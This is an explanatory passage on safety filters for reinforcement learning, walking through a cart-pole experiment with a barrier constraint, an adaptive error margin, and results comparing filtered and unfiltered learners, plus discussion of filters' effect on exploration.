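A safety filter checks the actions that another program plans and changes only those that would break a limit. Engineers can add one to almost any learner, including model-free learners, for which Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in safety guarantee.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a simulated cart-pole with a deliberately wrong starting model in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*. The simulated cart had a mass of 1 kg, the pole had a mass of 0.1 kg, and the length parameter was 0.5 m. The starting model used 1.5 kg, 0.05 kg and 0.4 m. The learner had to correct the model during its trials while getting the pole upright.

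The limit covered the cart's position p and velocity v together:

h = 1 − p²/2.5² − v²/3²

The cart is safe as long as h is not negative. Its speed can be up to 3 metres per second at the centre of the track and up to 2.4 metres per second at 1.5 metres from the centre, but it must be at rest at 2.5 metres.

At each time step, the planner proposes a force, and the filter solves

minimise (u − u_planned)² subject to h_next ≥ 0.3 h_now + S

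Without the margin S, the cart may lose at most 70 per cent of its remaining safety value h in one step. If h is 0.5 now, it must be at least 0.15 after the next step, so the cart has to approach the limit gradually. S allows for errors in the learned model. The computer compares earlier predictions with what happened and adjusts S, aiming for errors to exceed it only 2 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole learning process 100 times for each version:

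| Version | Safe throughout learning | Average lowest h |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | −1.69 |
| Filter that trusts the learned model | 19% | −0.013 |
| Filter with the margin S | 100% | 0.042 |

For a cart at rest, an h of −1.69 means the cart is 1.6 metres beyond the limit, while −0.013 means it is less than 2 centimetres beyond. The filter prevented the large violations even without a margin, and adding the margin removed the small ones. On a simulated quadrotor, where the model had the wrong mass and left out the wind, the filter with the margin was safe in 98 of 100 repetitions.

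In the learned model, the force affects the next state in proportion to its size, as it does in many machines. The filter can therefore find the best permitted force in about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for a more general model.

Whether filtering makes the learner worse depends on which actions the filter changes. Filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, according to As and colleagues, because they make actions safe without making them informative. A small example from Koller and colleagues supports this, as choosing the nearest safe control left the system standing still. In Schoellig and colleagues' cart-pole example, however, the filtered learner reached high scores after fewer interactions, probably because it wasted less time outside the permitted part of the track.

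Wendl and colleagues' handover rule also acts as a filter, and their proof shows that the loss disappears when the filter's model of the dynamics is exact, because the best safe policy then never needs correcting. Otherwise, the filter corrects that policy only because the model is uncertain, so corrections become rarer as the model improves. The learner has to collect data that improve the model in the states the best policy would visit, which is why Wendl and colleagues combine the handover rule with an exploration bonus.
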